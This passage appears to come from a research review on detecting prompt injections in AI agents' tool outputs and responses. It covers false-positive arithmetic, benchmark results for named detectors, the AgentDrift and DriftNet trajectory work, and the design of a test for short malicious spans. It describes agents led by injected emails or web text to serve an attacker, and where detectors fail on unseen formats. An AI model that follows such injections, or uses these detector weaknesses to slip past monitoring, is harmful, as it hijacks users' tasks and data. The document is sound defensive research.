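Suppose a detector flags a response if it flags any token in it, and each benign token independently has a probability $p$ of a false flag. The share of benign $n$-token responses that it flags is

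$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.01\%$, a detector is right about 99.99% of benign tokens but still flags 4.9% of benign 500-token responses, or about one in 20.

| Benign tokens flagged | Benign 500-token responses flagged | Benign 5,000-token responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

False flags tend to cluster, so they affect fewer responses than independent errors would. At a token error rate of 0.01%, about 5% of 500-token responses would contain a false flag if errors were independent, but only about 1% would if false flags always came in runs of five. A defender therefore has to measure the response error rate on complete responses, because the token error rate doesn't determine it.

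False alarms also add up over a task. If an agent writes ten benign responses per task and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 9.6% of tasks will have at least one. AgentDojo tasks had 3.5 tool outputs on average. At PIGuard's false positive rate of 29.5%, independent errors would have stopped about 70% of those tasks, but Liu measured 59.8%. Clustered errors and differences in the number of outputs per task could both explain the gap.

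### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of responses is malicious, and the detector has a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose one response in 10,000 is malicious and the detector catches 95% of malicious responses. In a million responses, it would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones.

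| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 100 | 48.7% |

At a 1% false positive rate, catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate must fall to about 0.0095%. If one flagged token is enough to raise an alarm, the detector can wrongly flag only about one in five million benign tokens.

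The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but a search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, shows the problem in practice. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched a month of discussions and proposed code changes for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injections. Excluding text from AI review tools and the projects' owners left 123 candidates. The researchers read them all and rejected 116. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of software that detects or removes injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which used a similar list of phrases, people also checked every match.

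A second check can help if it makes different errors from the first. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones in the first row of the table, about 46% of the alarms it confirms are real. But a security report that quotes an attack could easily cause a false alarm in both checks.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. A usable detector has to operate at a false positive rate below 1%, and that range contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

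A detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 and still catch no malicious responses at any false positive rate below 1%. This happens when 1% of benign responses score above every malicious response and the other 99% score below them all. Another detector might score 90% of malicious responses above every benign one and be unable to distinguish the other 10% from benign text. Its AUROC is only 0.95, but it catches 90% of malicious responses with no false alarms.

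*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separately measures how well a detector ranks prompts and how well it decides which ones to block. Liu's results show that the two can differ widely. PIGuard had an AUROC of 0.83 on AgentDojo but caught only 2.1% of injections at a 1% false positive rate. Giving another detector, Sheltron, the user's request raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its detection rate at the same false positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%.

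A detector's default threshold can be misleading. In *PromptShield* (2025), Meta's PromptGuard detector flagged 2.9% of benign texts and 22.8% of prompt injections at its default setting. At these rates, if one text in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than one in 1,000 flagged texts would be malicious.

### Fifteen detectors on new benchmarks

Liu's October 2026 re-evaluation tests whether a detector's score on one benchmark predicts how it will do on another. All the texts are inputs an agent would read.

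AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, both come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without an LLM or any attack, which produced 339 benign outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. For the matched AgentDojo set, he placed an attack wherever AgentDojo allows one and ran the same calls again. He labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the attack text would have been unreliable because AgentDojo changes line breaks and formatting. When he tried this early on, every output containing one particular attack was labelled benign.

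The matched set used three attack templates, and another set used five different ones. τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu inserted InjecAgent instructions into product names, which an outside seller might control. He excluded BIPIA attacks that appeared in PIGuard's training data.

The fifteen detectors date from 2023 to 2026 and have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows seven of them. The first two columns of figures give false positive rates at the default threshold. "Ordinary text" means project descriptions, business emails and web pages. The other columns give the share of injections caught at a 1% false positive rate.

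| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo, three attacks | AgentDojo, five other attacks | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 72.2% | 79.4% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 69.4% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
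| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 20.1% | 26.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 2.1% | 7.9% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Changing the attack templates within AgentDojo did little harm to detection. Ten of the fifteen detectors did better on the other five attacks, though two of those five were variants of a template in the first set. Changing the benchmark mattered much more, and not only for PIGuard. Prismor's detection rate fell from 72.2% on AgentDojo to 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron's rose from 20.1% to 95.2%. The rank correlation between detection rates on BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between the two agent benchmarks it was 0.28.

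Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks. Its training data included injections placed in documents and tool responses, but Liu found no exact copies of the benchmarks' attacks in that data. This supports his conclusion that a detector works best on text in the same form as its training data.

He also gave two general-purpose language models the user's request and asked them whether each tool output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something else. The models caught 54 to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks and 8 to 15% on BIPIA. The hardest BIPIA attacks were instructions to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard, which was trained on similar inputs, caught 93% of these, but no other method caught more than 39%.

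False positive rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but they did not predict the rates on ordinary text. Qualifire Sentinel, for instance, flagged 0.9% of clean AgentDojo outputs but 18.2% of ordinary text. A low false positive rate on tool outputs is therefore not enough to recommend a detector for responses.

The detection rates on AgentDojo are also less precise than one would expect from the number of texts. The matched set contains 585 benign outputs, but these appear to be three copies of the same 195, because outputs that the attack does not change are identical to the clean ones. One or two distinct outputs can therefore determine the 1% threshold. For one of the language models, the 95% confidence interval ran from 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu set each threshold on the same benign texts he used for the test, which favours the detectors.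 An attacker who adapted to a detector would probably lower its detection rate.

### Harmless text about attacks

*PIDS-Bench* tests detectors on benign prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about security or system prompts. Its best detector had an AUROC of 0.998 and flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts. It flagged 31% of 872 prompts about such topics from public collections.

A different threshold could not fix these false alarms. In one training run, 32% of all attack-like benign prompts scored at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among thresholds that kept the F1 score at 95% or higher, the lowest false positive rate on the public prompts averaged 22.6%. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written, but many remained on the public ones. A test that uses only specially written examples could therefore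 make a detector look much better than it is.

These were all prompts, but a response can cause the same problem. If the research agent quotes an injection from a web page to warn about it, its honest response contains the same tokens as a malicious one.

### Labels for each step of an agent's work

*AgentDrift*, from September 2026, tests whether a detector can distinguish successful attacks from resisted ones and from harmless text. Its dataset has 12,536 trajectories (records of an agent's steps) and 71,024 step labels. A step consists of the agent's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's result. Each step is labeled as benign, bringing in an injection that the agent later follows, serving the attacker, or containing an injection that the agent refuses.

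The 1,500 hard negatives are harmless trajectories that look suspicious. In one, an email asks for a document to be sent to an audit address at the user's own company. At least one of 26 suspicious keywords appears in 97% of hard negatives, compared with 71% of successful attacks. The language model that had generated the data was unreliable at checking it. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mainly because they looked suspicious, but the researchers read 1,200 trajectories of all kinds and judged 99.6% of the labels correct.

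*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small network on these data. The network turns the text of each step into an embedding and adds four numbers that describe the email and web addresses in the tool call, such as whether a recipient is outside the user's known contacts. It then uses the whole trajectory to predict whether an attack succeeded and to label each step. It runs on the log alone, without access to the agent's model. The training and test trajectories came from different task templates.

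The table shows the detection results. The simple classifier uses counts of steps, suspicious keywords, outside recipients and similar features.

| Kind of trajectory | Number in the test | DriftNet flagged | Simple classifier flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 775 | 98.5% | 57.9% |
| Benign | 525 | 1.5% | 9.0% |
| Attack that the agent resisted | 218 | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Hard negative | 204 | 2.9% | 8.3% |

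The difference between DriftNet and the simple classifier was largest for attacks that affected only part of a trajectory. When the agent served the attacker for one or two steps and then recovered, DriftNet caught 98.6% of attacks and the simple classifier caught 11.1%.

In this test, 98.2% of DriftNet's alarms were real, but 45% of the trajectories were successful attacks. If only one in 10,000 trajectories were a successful attack, about 0.7% of alarms would be real at the same error rates. A stricter threshold might not help much, since DriftNet gave 12 of its 14 false alarms a probability above 0.99.

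In 98.7% of successful attacks, DriftNet identified the exact step where the injection entered. The steps it marked as serving the attacker overlapped with the true ones, with an average IoU of 0.979. When the agent waited before acting on the injection, these figures fell to 94.9% and 0.936. The labels apply to whole steps, so the results don't show whether DriftNet could find ten malicious tokens within a step.

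One language model generated all the trajectories, which left patterns that a detector could exploit. About 29% of the injections use the same invented web domain. In four of the five subject areas, most of the invented users appear in only one kind of trajectory. A lookup table of users from the training data could therefore separate successful attacks from other trajectories with 86.9% accuracy on DriftNet's test set.

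Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that this can't explain the localisation results, but it might explain much of them. A user's identity often reveals the type of attack, and the type nearly determines where the injection enters. In the full dataset, a rule that guesses step 3 when the agent serves the attacker until the end, and step 2 otherwise, would be right for 94.8% of successful attacks. The email trajectories are better evidence because the same users appear in every category. DriftNet caught 98.7% of attacks there and flagged 0.5% of the other trajectories, so it does not depend on users' identities alone.

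### A test for short malicious spans

A test of whether a detector can find a few malicious tokens in a response would need to meet five requirements. Existing tests meet some of them.

| Requirement | Closest existing test | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' responses, with malicious tokens marked | XG-Guard's tests use agents' responses | Token labels |
| Span length and response length varied independently | MINE varies the length of the context | Responses, and independent variation of the span |
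| Quoted or discussed attacks among the benign cases | PIDS-Bench | Responses |
| Unseen types of attack | Liu's re-evaluation | Responses, and attackers who adapt |
| Results at a fixed low false positive rate | Liu's re-evaluation | Enough distinct benign texts for rates well below 1% |

Tests need to vary the lengths of the malicious span and the full response separately, because the malicious share of a response doesn't determine how hard the attack is to detect. A 10-token span in a 500-token response and a 100-token span in a 5,000-token response both make up 2% of the text. Under the independence assumptions used earlier, the mean token score has a signal-to-noise ratio about 3.2 times as high in the longer response.

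The text around a test injection should also be realistic. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), ProtectAI v2 gave a harmlessly worded injection a score of 0.52 on its own and 0.07 inside a benign document, but meaningless padding of the same length raised the score. Using filler to lengthen test responses could therefore give misleading results about the effect of length.

Researchers can find out what a detector reacts to by comparing its results on different versions of the same text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* does this for tool outputs, using a clean version, one with a harmless sentence for a human reader, one with harmless text formatted like an attack, and one with an attack that has no special formatting. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) pairs a command with a request to classify the same command in quotation marks. A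 test of the research agent's answer could combine these ideas by using four versions: one containing the malicious instruction, one quoting it in a warning, one containing an instruction the user requested, and one with no instruction.

To test a detector on unseen attacks, researchers should leave whole attack types out of the training data, not just individual sentences. For example, a detector trained on instructions to send files could be tested on trigger phrases or altered tool arguments. Researchers should also vary the text format. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested detectors on the same web pages in three text formats. Of the attacks that the model GPT-OSS caught, it flagged 18.5% in only one format.

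Confirming a low false positive rate requires many benign responses. *PVDetector* (2026) set thresholds for a rate of at most 1% using 100 benign queries, but one false alarm among 100 is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. Researchers would need about 3,000 benign responses without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. These responses should be separate from those used to set the threshold and cover each length, since thresholds set on short prompts failed on long ones for some of the long-context probes. Thousands of responses from a few templates would be weaker evidence, because responses from the same template tend to cause the same false alarms.
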